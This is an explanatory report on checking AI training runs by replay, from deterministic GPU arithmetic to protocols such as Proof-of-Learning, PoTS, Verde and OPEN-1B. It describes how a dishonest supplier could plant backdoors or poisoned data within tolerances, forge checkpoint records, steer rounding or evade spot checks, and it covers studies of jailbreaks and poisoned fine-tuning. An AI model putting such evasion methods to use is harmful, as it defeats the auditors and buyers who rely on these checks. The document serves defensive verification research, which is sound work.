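### What a deterministic mode guarantees

Software makers use "deterministic" for both determinism and bitwise reproducibility, so the two are easy to confuse. NVIDIA separates them in one of its libraries, which offers three settings for adding up a list of numbers. With no guarantee, the result may change each time. "Run-to-run" determinism, the default, adds the numbers in a fixed order to give the same bits every time on one GPU. "GPU-to-GPU" determinism also gives the same bits on different NVIDIA GPUs, by sorting the numbers into a fixed set of size ranges before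 adding them. So far these settings apply only to sums and similar operations.

PyTorch's documentation doesn't guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even in deterministic mode. The mode replaces non-deterministic operations where it can, and normally stops with an error where it can't. But users can choose to get a warning instead, in which case the fast attention kernels keep using their non-deterministic code. A buyer who is told that deterministic mode was on therefore also needs to know whether the supplier chose errors or warnings.

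In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) show that image generation can be deterministic on one type of GPU without being reproducible on another. They tested six models, and every repeated run with the same prompt, seed, batch and type of GPU produced bit-identical images. When they compared one of the models on two generations of NVIDIA GPU, no image matched exactly, a difference that a test for determinism alone would have missed.

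Making a computation exactly repeatable usually slows it down. The figures below come from very different workloads. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* covers a reinforcement learning library, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) collects results for inference.

| Source | What stays identical | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | Repeated operations on one machine, with NVIDIA's cuDNN library | About 15 per cent |
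| NVIDIA | Large sums on different NVIDIA GPUs | 20 to 30 per cent more time |
| verl | Repeated reinforcement-learning runs | 10 to 30 per cent lower throughput, and more if a second model grades the answers |
| *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* | A language model's answers at any batch size | About 61.5 per cent at first, later about 34 per cent |

The supplier has to accept this overhead during the original run, because a buyer can't make a finished run deterministic. AMD and verl both recommend their deterministic modes for debugging, not production, so an ordinary supplier probably left them off.

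### Imitating another chip's arithmetic

If the buyer's chips differ from the supplier's, the buyer could accept small differences in the training results. Badash and colleagues object that nobody has proved this safe against a dishonest supplier, who might hide a harmful change within those differences. Their alternative, Hawkeye, is software that reproduces tensor core arithmetic bit for bit on a CPU.

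Researchers found the order in which a tensor core adds numbers by giving it a group of large numbers that sum to zero, along with some tiny ones. If the chip adds the large numbers separately, they cancel before any tiny ones are added and don't affect the result. If it mixes the large and tiny numbers, rounding loses some of the tiny ones. By testing every possible group, they reconstructed the whole order. They used similar tests to find how the chip rounds and handles subnormal numbers.

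The imitation matched the real chips on all 100,000 randomly generated 16 × 16 matrix multiplications. The paper opens with a four-term sum that gives 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100, but later finds that the two chips' generations add in the same way. The sums may have differed because the chips were running different kernels. Cooper and colleagues' measurements support the later finding, since the A100 and L40S agreed on all nine of their tensor-core tests and the H100 differed from both every time.

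Hawkeye is far too slow to replay a whole run. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took between 40 and 53 seconds on a laptop-class processor, which is roughly 3 billion operations a second. At that rate, a single training step for a model with a billion weights and a batch of a million tokens would take about 25 days, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. An auditor could still use Hawkeye to check individual multiplications. Badash and colleagues have not yet covered attention or built the method into a complete model. No imitation can recover the order in which atomic additions arrived unless the supplier recorded it.

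Hawkeye reproduces what happens inside a tensor core, but a large multiplication uses many tensor-core instructions in an order that a library selects. NVIDIA doesn't fully disclose how its main matrix library, cuBLAS, selects that order. Yang and colleagues reconstructed it from the outside and wrote their own kernels to follow it. The kernels matched cuBLAS bit for bit on the H100 and two newer chips, except in one case that the team attributes to a bug in cuBLAS. Because the kernels run on the same tensor cores as cuBLAS, the match doesn't test Hawkeye's account of the circuits. An auditor who wanted to check a cuBLAS multiplication on an ordinary processor would need both Hawkeye and the reconstructed order.

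### Identical results on three generations of GPU

Cooper and colleagues instead changed the kernels so that every GPU performs the same steps. Their system, ReproFuse, uses ordinary fused multiply-adds, whose results IEEE 754 specifies to the last bit, instead of tensor cores. The shape of the matrices alone determines the order of addition, and the system uses no atomic operations or autotuning.

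In seven test multiplications, ReproFuse gave identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100 every time, and LayerCast never did. LayerCast is an earlier method that computes in 32-bit precision but leaves the order of operations to NVIDIA's library.

The researchers also had three language models answer questions from four benchmarks. With the models' default 16-bit arithmetic, the text of the answers differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31 to 100 per cent of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark. LayerCast reduced this to 0.51 per cent or less. With ReproFuse, the text still differed for only one question, because of the attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't replace.

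The text overstates how closely the GPUs' results match, because two GPUs can produce the same word even if their underlying numbers differ slightly. The researchers also compared the gap between the scores of the two most probable tokens. This gap was bit-for-bit identical on the H100 and the other chips at only 9.6 per cent of positions, again because ReproFuse replaces only some of the kernels. Such small differences hardly matter for a chatbot, but in training each one could pass into the gradients and then the weights.

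More precision doesn't eliminate the divergence either. Cooper and colleagues found that when the rounding noise is ten times smaller, about a tenth as many tokens change, but no level of precision stops the changes altogether.

ReproFuse ran between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but LayerCast is a slow baseline. Compared with kernels that use tensor cores, ReproFuse's multiplications typically took 2.4 times as long during text generation and 5.6 times as long during prompt processing. Training is more like prompt processing, since it handles many tokens at once, so the larger slowdown is probably the better estimate for a replay.

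### DeepSeek-V4's deterministic training

DeepSeek built its V4 models with deterministic kernels whose results do not depend on batch size. This is strong evidence that determinism is practical at the scale of a leading model. The company did this for debugging and consistency, not outside verification. If the loss suddenly jumps during training, engineers can repeat the run and look for the numerical cause. DeepSeek also wanted results from pretraining, later training and inference to match bit for bit.

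*DeepSeek-V4* describes three repairs to the backward pass. In attention, atomic additions used to sum the gradients in the order they arrived. Each processor on the GPU now has its own storage area for gradients, and a final step adds the contents of these areas in a fixed order. In the mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, several GPUs used to contend for positions in the same storage area. The engineers now set the order of the tokens beforehand and give each GPU a separate area. The third repair is to a small matrix multiplication that the GPU has to split into parts to run efficiently. The GPU now saves the results of the parts separately, then adds them in a fixed order.

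DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library and turned off compiler shortcuts that alter rounding. It describes the overhead of determinism as minimal but gives no overall figure. It reports that its matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual method in most major cases.

These fixes address variation caused by random ordering of operations and by batch size. Different generations of tensor core still add numbers differently, so a replay would need chips that add the same way as the originals. It would also need the training data, which DeepSeek has not released.

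### Training runs and other makers' chips

AMD's guide describes a small test in which engineers trained an eight-layer version of DeepSeek-V4's design twice on AMD's MI355X chips and compared the reported losses. Even with the general deterministic settings on, two groups of kernels in the backward pass made the losses differ. The configuration that did repeat exactly turns off many fast kernels and uses so much memory that it fits only short texts. AMD calls it a correctness harness, not a training recipe. DeepSeek's engineers evidently avoided most of the slowdown and extra memory use by writing their own kernels, so a supplier who uses standard software may not be able to do the same.

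This test compared AMD chips only with other AMD chips. Yang and colleagues have written two programs, one for NVIDIA's instruction set and one for AMD's, that check whether two compiled kernels must always give identical bits. Neither compares a kernel for NVIDIA chips with one for AMD chips. Cooper and colleagues argue that their method should work on any chip that implements IEEE 754 multiply-adds correctly, but they tested only NVIDIA GPUs and call agreement between makers an open problem. Their argument is plausible because the standard determines the result of each single operation, but different compilers could still reorder or fuse the steps.

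Most of the cross-GPU measurements cover only inference. To replay training exactly on different hardware, the backward pass, weight updates and gradient exchange must also match over many thousands of steps. The RepOps library and OPEN-1B attempt this by fixing the order of operations throughout training. A buyer without such software needs to match the supplier's GPU model, the number and arrangement of GPUs, and the exact software versions, including the version of the driver, which connects the operating system to the GPU. Yang and colleagues point out that the driver sometimes does the final translation of a kernel into machine code, so even a routine driver update could change the bits of the result.

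## Protocols and trial runs that check training by replaying it

An outside auditor may want to confirm that the training data, code, seed and checkpoints a supplier publishes produced the published weights. Repeating the whole run takes as much compute as training the model, and on ordinary GPUs even a faithful repeat would end with different weights. A practical protocol must therefore specify how much of the run the auditor repeats and how closely the results must match.

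### Accepting weights that are close enough

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, allow small differences. The supplier saves the weights every $k$ steps and records which data each step used. The auditor loads one set of saved weights, $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps to get $W'_{t+k}$, and accepts the supplier's own $W_{t+k}$ if

$$d(W_{t+k},\,W'_{t+k})<\delta.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two sets of weights. The auditor sets the tolerance $\delta$ above the differences that hardware alone causes, but far below the distance between two separate training runs. To save work, the auditor recomputes only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, because a forged record is likely to contain unusually large ones.

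One main use of the protocol was to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief who has copied the final weights should not be able to produce a convincing training record with less computation than training took. Jia and colleagues argued that the thief would have to run training backwards from the final weights, which would take at least as much computation as running it forwards.

Other researchers soon found forgeries that needed less computation. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) discusses an attack in which the thief invents a series of checkpoints leading to the stolen weights, with each gap much smaller than $\delta$. The thief then alters the training data so that training on it hardly changes the weights. An auditor who repeats any stretch of this record gets almost the same weights they started with, which are within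 $\delta$ of the next checkpoint.

Fang and colleagues found that an auditor can defeat this attack by comparing weights after fewer steps, with a smaller tolerance. But they built other attacks that need less computation and work across different settings, and they conclude that proving such a protocol secure will require a better theory of how deep learning optimises. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2025), Chang, Jiang and colleagues report that the ownership protocols based on repeated training remain broken. They also broke a newer kind that checks only statistics of the training record.

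Even a secure ownership protocol would not assure the buyer that a model has no backdoor. A supplier hiding a backdoor has trained a model, and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than an honest run would cost. Adding a backdoor also doesn't require a large change in the weights, so the tampering could fit within the tolerance or in one of the smaller updates that the auditor skips.

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, took up a question closer to the buyer's, namely which data produced a given set of weights. Their test relies on the fact that a language model is temporarily better at predicting text on which it has just trained. For a document $x$ and weights $W$, they measure memorisation as

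$$M(x,W)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\in D_v}\big[L(x',W)\big]-L(x,W),$$

the average loss on a set of held-out documents $D_v$ minus the loss on $x$. In experiments with GPT-2 and the open Pythia models, average memorisation of each stretch of data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after it. Checkpoints that the researchers invented by interpolation did not show this pattern. The auditor only has to run the model on about 1 per cent of the data, so these tests cost about 1.3 per cent as much as training.

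The supplier must also derive its seed from hashes of all the training documents, plus a 32-bit number of its own choice. The seed determines the initial weights and the data order. Changing a single character in the data would change both unpredictably, so the supplier cannot write documents that push the weights in a chosen direction at a chosen point in training. This rule also limits the tampering with random numbers that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. The supplier can try different values of the 32-bit number, but there are only about 4.3 billion.

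The memorisation test can't reveal undisclosed data, because the auditor doesn't know what text to test. Large additions of such data show up as an unusually big change in the weights between two checkpoints. The smallest addition in the experiments was 5 per cent of one segment of the run, or about 25 million tokens, and it came from a different kind of source. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and cannot yet detect backdoors.

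*PoTS*, published in October 2025, describes a protocol designed to catch backdoors during training. After each step, the auditor starts from the same weights and batch as the supplier, recomputes the update for only the model's last layers, and rejects the step if the distance between its layers and the supplier's exceeds a threshold. Gradients reach the last layers first, so the auditor can skip most of the backward pass. In the best case, the check took a third as long as the training step.

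In tests, the team fine-tuned four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on poisoned examples that taught them to refuse harmless requests or answer dangerous ones. For three of the models, checking only the output layer detected batches in which 10 per cent of the examples were poisoned. For the fourth, Llama 3.2 1B, the share had to reach about 50 per cent, though checking a few more layers improved detection.

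A real supplier could spread poisoned examples much more thinly than that. The comparison also covers only the layers the auditor recomputes. A supplier who updates those layers honestly but edits an earlier layer by hand would pass, because the next check starts from the edited weights. *PoTS* also needs identical hardware on both sides, and it needs the weights from before and after every step it checks, which few suppliers keep after training.

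### Recording how the supplier rounded

If a replay must match the original training run exactly, a trainer can't hide a change within an allowed margin of error. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved exact matching across different GPUs by computing in 64-bit precision and rounding to 32 bits after each layer. Two GPUs usually disagree only in the last digits, which the rounding removes. But occasionally a result falls so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that the GPUs round it in opposite directions. Similarly, if they were rounding to whole numbers, one GPU might compute 2.4999 and round it to 2, while the other computed 2.5001 and rounded it to 3.

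The supplier therefore logs the direction of rounding whenever a result is near a midpoint, and the auditor copies that direction. The log has to leave out results near a whole number, because if the supplier rounds 3.0001 down to 3 and the auditor has 2.9999, copying "down" would give the auditor 2.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The supplier and auditor got identical weights in every pairing when they used the log, but not when they rounded without it. Training took the supplier 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times.

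The auditor repeats the entire training. Both sides store hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, a structure in which each hash summarises the hashes below it, so a single hash at the top represents the whole run. If the top hashes differ, the two sides work down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. A judge then needs to repeat only the short stretch of training before that checkpoint. This also protects the supplier, since an auditor can't prove an accusation without showing where the training went wrong.

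Storage is the main practical obstacle. For GPT-2, the compressed log took about 20 megabytes per 512-token step, although the auditor needed only about 21 of its entries. At that rate, the log for a run of 400 billion tokens would be about 16 petabytes, even for a model as small as GPT-2.

The supplier also controls the log, so if it knows which GPU the auditor will use, it could choose which way to round at each close call and keep whichever resulting model suits it best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this couldn't plant a chosen backdoor, since the declared data and the recipe stay fixed, but they leave a full analysis to future work. Summers and Dinneen's experiment, in which changing one bit had about as much effect as changing the seed, supports their argument.

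Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Verde*. The method assumes that differences between GPUs always stay within the digits that the rounding discards, but nothing guarantees this.

### Refereed disputes between two trainers

Verde comes from Gensyn, a company building a network where customers can train models on strangers' GPUs. The customer pays at least two providers to run the same training program. If their final hashes agree, the customer accepts the result. If not, a referee looks for the first point where the runs differ.

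Each provider sends the referee hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints. The referee picks out the first interval in which the runs part ways, and the providers repeat only that interval, with more closely spaced checkpoints. They continue until the disputed interval is a single training step. Even with many rounds, the repeated training adds up to

$$\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20^2}+\tfrac{1}{20^3}+\dots=\tfrac{1}{19},$$

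or about 5 per cent of the original run. Within the disputed step, the providers then send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation. The referee finds the first operation where they disagree and, if they gave it the same inputs, recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so the customer can act as referee.

The customer gets the correct result as long as one provider is honest. If all of them return the same wrong answer, no dispute arises. A buyer of a finished model would have to pay an honest provider to repeat the whole run, and the original supplier would have to take part in any dispute. A cryptographic proof of correct training would not need an honest second provider, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the training.

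Two honest providers with different GPUs must get the same bits, or they would accuse each other. To ensure this, Gensyn wrote a library called RepOps (reproducible operations). When it multiplies matrices, it computes different entries of the result in parallel but adds the products within each entry in a fixed order. In Verde's tests, training a Llama model with a billion parameters using RepOps took 67 per cent longer than with standard software on an A100, and 374 per cent longer on a T4, a GPU with much less memory. This early version of RepOps worked only in 32-bit precision and on one GPU at a time.

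### How OPEN-1B makes every step repeatable

Gensyn went beyond both limits in September 2026 with *OPEN-1B*, a language model whose pretraining anyone can replay step by step on a single NVIDIA GPU, Apple computer or ordinary processor. This required Gensyn to fix the arithmetic on each chip, the order of the data, and the order in which the GPUs combine their gradients.

RepOps makes arithmetic consistent across devices by fixing the order of addition and always rounding after a multiplication and again after the addition that follows. It also replaces subnormal numbers with zero on every device, because Apple's GPUs do so. It computes the random number at position $i$ directly from the seed and $i$, so every device gets the same number. In an ordinary random number generator, each draw depends on the earlier ones and on how the GPU divides the work.

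Most of the matrix multiplications use 8-bit integers. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't matter. This lets the model use tensor cores, whose order of addition varies between chips.

Conventional software puts the training data in a different batch order when the number of GPUs changes. OPEN-1B instead uses a single stream of text that depends only on the seed and the list of data files. The stream is cut into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With $R$ GPUs, GPU number $r$ takes every window whose number leaves remainder $r$ when divided by $R$. Each training step therefore uses the same windows however many GPUs there are, though different GPUs may process them.

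The run used 48 GPUs, eight in each of six machines. Within each machine, the software adds the gradients in order of GPU number. It then adds the totals from different machines in fixed pairs, and adds the results of those pairs in turn. During an audit, one device does the work of all 48 GPUs in sequence and adds the gradients in the same groupings. Processors and NVIDIA GPUs can round a division differently, so both the original run and the replay take averages by multiplying by a stored reciprocal.

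The published hash for each step covers every GPU's share of the data, weights, gradients and optimizer averages. Gensyn's engineers had to restart the run several times from earlier checkpoints, and used these hashes to confirm that the repeated steps gave the same results.

### What reproducibility cost the model

OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion parameters. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, which took 27.8 days of active training on 48 H100 GPUs. The company also measured how fast the same architecture trains with ordinary, well-optimised PyTorch on the same cluster.

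| Software on 48 GPUs | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 1,136,000 | – |
| OPEN-1B, 8-bit, without hashes | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
| OPEN-1B, 8-bit, hashing every step | 169,400 | 6.7 times |
| RepOps, 16-bit, without hashes | 129,100 | 8.8 times |

Gensyn reports a slowdown of about five times, but 6.7 is the better figure for the released run, which hashed every step. Hashing takes about six seconds per step, and Gensyn expects to eliminate nearly all of that by moving the work onto the GPUs. The figure of five also reflects a speedup from the switch to 8-bit arithmetic. At equal precision, the reproducible software is almost nine times slower.

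On a single machine, the 8-bit version was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch. The gap narrows on six machines largely because the cluster's slow network delays PyTorch more, so the slowdown might be larger on a cluster with a faster network. Verde's much lower overhead of 67 per cent comes from a comparison in 32-bit precision, where the standard software is slower too.

OPEN-1B is also weaker than OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model of similar size. In Gensyn's comparison after pretraining, OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on the main set of benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. It scored 48.6 against 67.5 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, but did better on one set of science questions. Gensyn attributes the gap to the amount of training data. OLMo 2 1B had trained on 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as OPEN-1B, and Gensyn could not afford a comparable run with the slow software.

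The 8-bit arithmetic probably contributed as well. When Gensyn trained the same architecture on the same data with 16-bit PyTorch, the loss after 400 billion tokens was about 0.2 lower. That is a substantial difference, equal to the drop in OPEN-1B's loss on held-out text between 50 billion and 400 billion tokens. Gensyn chose 8-bit arithmetic to make the reproducible software faster, so this reduction in quality is also a consequence of making training reproducible.

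### How much of the run an auditor can check

If a supplier altered one of the 80,957 steps, an auditor who replays 100 steps at random finds it with probability

$$\frac{100}{80{,}957}\approx 0.12\ \text{per cent}.$$

A supplier could swap the weights for those of a different, backdoored model in a single step. An auditor who also measured the distances between published checkpoints would probably notice such a large jump, but might miss a small edit to the weights.

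If the supplier altered $m$ steps and the auditor replays $n$ of the $N$ steps in the run, the chance of finding at least one altered step is about $1-(1-m/N)^n$. Spot checks therefore work well against cheating that continues throughout the run.

| Altered steps | 100 steps replayed | 1,000 steps replayed | 10,000 steps replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 81 (0.1% of the run) | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
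| 810 (1% of the run) | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures include only the steps that the auditor chose to check, and the real workload is larger. Gensyn publishes checkpoints only every 100 steps, so an auditor who picks a step at random must replay about 50 steps on average from the previous checkpoint. A hundred spot checks therefore require about 5,000 steps of computation.

The auditor can compare hashes at the extra steps too, but this covers the run unevenly. The auditor checks the last step before a checkpoint only if it picks that step, so a supplier would make its change there. Replaying whole intervals from one checkpoint to the next is better. Replaying fifty intervals also takes 5,000 steps, and it gives the auditor a 6 per cent chance of finding a single altered step anywhere in the run.

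On one machine, OPEN-1B's software processed about 5,300 tokens per second per GPU. If a replay runs at the same speed, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 25 hours for an interval of 100 steps. It would need 52 days for fifty intervals and about two and a half years for the whole run. Gensyn therefore proposes that many independent auditors each replay a small part. 810 auditors with one H100 each could replay all the intervals in a day or two.

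Somebody would have to assign the intervals, because if 810 auditors each picked one at random, about 37 per cent of the run would remain unchecked. The buyer must also know who the auditors are, because a dishonest supplier could pose as an independent auditor and vouch for the interval it altered. Anyone can confirm a reported mismatch by replaying the interval, but confirming a reported match takes as much work as the original check. Gensyn gives no figures on how much of the run outsiders have replayed.

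### What a perfect match proves

If every interval matches, from the initial weights to the file the buyer downloaded, then the declared data and code alone produced the weights in that file. Gensyn also had little opportunity to tamper with the random numbers, because they all come from one seed, 42, which programmers often use by convention.

A match does not prove that the data are harmless. The auditor knows which documents went into the training, but not what the model learned from them, so Gensyn goes too far when it writes that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in the model. The data set contains 332 million documents, and Gensyn relied mainly on the original publishers' filters. A replay would not reveal any poisoned examples that the filtering missed.

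A replay also relies on the software that performs it. Gensyn has released the training code and the audit program, but it describes RepOps as proprietary. If auditors can run the RepOps library but not inspect it, a match shows only that the library gives the same result twice, not that it performs the training Gensyn describes. Other programmers could settle this by writing their own version of the library from the published rules and checking that it produces the same hashes.

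Gensyn has a commercial interest in this kind of verification. It promotes reproducible AI for decentralised computing networks and prediction markets in its documentation, and Ortega, Decker and Boneville present a packaged product built on RepOps. Auditors can check the hashes without trusting the company. The speed comparisons are Gensyn's own measurements, although much of what they show is unfavourable to its product.

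This run covers only pretraining. A supplier who fine-tunes OPEN-1B into a chatbot would also have to make the fine-tuning repeatable, or the buyer would know the origin of the base model but not of the chatbot they use.

### Certifying the run with security chips

Certification by trusted hardware, also called attestation, avoids both the slowdown of reproducible arithmetic and the work of replaying the training. Aguirre and Millet describe a working demonstration called AICert, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute built with the company Mithril Security. It uses the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. The chip records hashes of the server's basic software at startup, so any later modification would show. After training, it issues a certificate that ties the hashes of the code and data to the resulting weights. A buyer who has the data can check that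 the data's hash matches the one in the certificate.

When Aguirre and Millet published the demonstration in July 2024, it covered only fine-tuning, required publicly available data and ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud. No third party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet suggest a certificate could show that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they acknowledge that the project doesn't yet address poisoned data.

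The certificate is also only as trustworthy as the secret key the hardware signs it with. Srivastava and colleagues warn that if an attacker extracts this key from even one GPU, customers lose all the security guarantees, because the attacker could then sign certificates for training that never took place. A supplier that owns its servers has physical access to them and can take its time extracting the key. A replay doesn't depend on any secret, so a buyer who doubts the result can repeat the computation on their own machine, even years later, if the data and checkpoints are still available.

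## Reruns of fully open language models

A buyer can retrain a model and get exactly the same weights only if the supplier designed the training for that, as Gensyn did with OPEN-1B. Several other developers publish their data and code but train with ordinary GPU software, so anyone who repeats the training gets different weights. A buyer can still compare the original model with a rerun, but whether they learn anything from it depends on how much two runs differ when both use the published data and code.

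### Open weights and fully open models

Unlike an open-weight model, a fully open one comes with its training data and code, and usually with intermediate checkpoints. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases against 24 pretraining criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 criteria on average, and none provided the training code or enough information to reproduce the data. The 14 fully open releases met 16.1 on average, and all provided both. Islam and Zaman sorted the releases by access to code and data, which partly explains the gap.

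None of the fully open releases adequately reported how its data was divided by language or how much its training data overlapped with the benchmarks. Newer releases aren't always better documented. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both met 17 criteria, but Olmo 3 lost credit that OLMo 2 had received for reporting how much computing the final training used, who provided it, and which other models the base model depends on. The audit covers only documents, so it does not establish that a rerun of any of these models would succeed.

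A buyer who wants a usable chatbot also needs the stages after pretraining, together called post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that includes them. The developer, the US non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), published separate data sets for fine-tuning on example answers, for training on preferences between answers, and for reinforcement learning. In an independent item-by-item check, *OLMo*, the European Open Source AI Index found data, weights and code for both the base model and the finished one.

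*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly complete release from Swiss public institutions, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one for a model trained on AMD's chips. Ai2 announced the newest suite in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026. It updates the approach of Pythia, a set of small research models from 2023. Marin is a project based at Stanford.

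| Release and parameters | Published for the base model | Published for post-training | Missing, or awkward for a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million to 12 billion | Data, code, 154 checkpoints per run | None | Post-training; the models are also weak by current standards |
| Olmo 3, 7 and 32 billion | Data, code, logs, all intermediate checkpoints | Data, code and checkpoints, including reinforcement learning | Full details of computing and of dependence on other models |
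| Apertus 1.5, 8 and 70 billion | Data, code, major checkpoints | Data, code and a checkpoint for each stage, including reinforcement learning | Training starts from Apertus 1.0, so a full rerun covers two generations |
| Marin base models, 8 and 32 billion | Data, code, technical retrospectives | None for these two models | Post-training; a breakdown of the data by language |
| Instella-MoE, 16 billion | Data mixtures, code, checkpoints for each stage | The same, including reinforcement learning | The recipe is for AMD chips |
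| Olmicro, 275 million to 2.7 billion | Data, code, 1,707 checkpoints | None for the five models | Post-training |

Reinforcement learning is difficult to rerun even when the developer publishes everything. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer can publish the prompts and the scoring method in advance, but a buyer can't vet the answers beforehand because the model writes them during training. As soon as a rerun's weights differ slightly from the original's, the model starts to learn from different text.

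The recipe for a finished model also includes decisions its developers made during training. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times to compare settings, and they merged the weights of two parallel runs in the middle of training the 32-billion-parameter base model. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the team later resumed that model's reinforcement learning to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. A buyer can copy these decisions, or repeat the comparisons and perhaps choose differently.

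Some projects make only their post-training open. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an effort to build fully open search agents, cites Tülu 3, which published its post-training data, code and recipes but builds on Meta's Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 met only 8 of Islam and Zaman's 24 criteria. If Llama 3.1's weights contained a backdoor, a buyer who reran Tülu 3's post-training would start from those weights, and the backdoor might well remain.

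### Fifty Pythia runs

Pythia originally had one training run for each model size. To find out how much the seed matters, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) trained nine more at each of the five smallest sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, bringing the total at those sizes to 50. All the runs used the same code, settings and documents, but the new seeds changed the initial weights and how the software shuffled the documents and packed them into batches.

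Models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks, with two exceptions. Their individual answers agreed much less. The researchers compared each model's answers with those of the original run by Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5 early in training and stayed there. If questions have four options and the models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25 per cent, and a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on about 62 per cent of the questions. Guesswork probably accounts for part of the disagreement, since models this small don't know many of the answers.

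The two exceptions were the 410-million-parameter runs with seeds 3 and 4. Only these runs had accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and only they had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in training loss. Statistics of their weights departed from the usual pattern long before their scores dropped, but the researchers could not use those statistics to predict a run's final score reliably until at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps had passed.

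At the largest size, two of the ten runs that followed the recipe went wrong. A buyer whose only rerun scores well below the supplier's model therefore can't conclude that the supplier misdescribed the recipe, because the rerun itself may have gone wrong. Fifty small models are too few to show how often this happens with large ones.

### How 150 models respond to jailbreaks

A benchmark of knowledge may miss differences in how models respond to misuse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured these differences with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will comply with it. (This is a different team from the Chang and colleagues who studied ownership protocols.) The study started from DataDecide, a collection of models that Ai2 trained to compare data recipes, each of which is a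 particular set of documents with its filtering and mixing. For each of 25 recipes, DataDecide contains three models with a billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens with a different seed.

The team gave all 75 models the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, to produce 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and another model, WildGuard, judged which answers were refusals. A model's profile is the share of its answers to each prompt that were not refusals.

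The researchers then correlated the profiles of every pair of models. A correlation of 1 means that the two shares rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt. With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical models would fall short of 1, so they corrected for the noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $r$ is the measured correlation, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the two models' reliabilities, estimated from how well each model's odd-numbered answers agree with its even-numbered ones. On one recipe, a measured correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of about 0.945 give a corrected value of 0.984.

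Two post-trained copies of one pretraining run had a corrected correlation of 0.984, averaged over the 25 recipes. The average was 0.811 for two runs on the same data with different seeds, and only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the data recipe differed too. The order was the same in every recipe. Copies also agreed much more closely than separate runs at 150 and 300 million parameters, where the team tested only one recipe.

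The data had more influence on how often a model refused requests. Differences between recipes accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in models' average non-refusal rates, differences between runs of the same recipe for 32 per cent, and the order of the post-training examples for 19 per cent.

WildGuard does not classify these answers very accurately. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 53 per cent, which an audit by hand reduced to about 28 per cent. But when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four of the models without knowing which model wrote them, copies still agreed with each other more than separate runs did, so the existence of the gap is more certain than its size.

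### A rerun from identical starting weights

Chang and colleagues also retrained one of the released models from its original seed. DataDecide's checkpoints come without their training settings, so the team recovered the settings from Ai2's scripts. To check the seed, they generated initial weights from it and compared them with the released checkpoint from before the first training step, and every number matched. They also confirmed the order of the data, but could not match the type of GPU or the exact versions of the software libraries.

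The same test would help against a dishonest supplier. If the initial weights match those that a standard generator produces from the declared seed, the supplier can't have drawn them from a secret distribution of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

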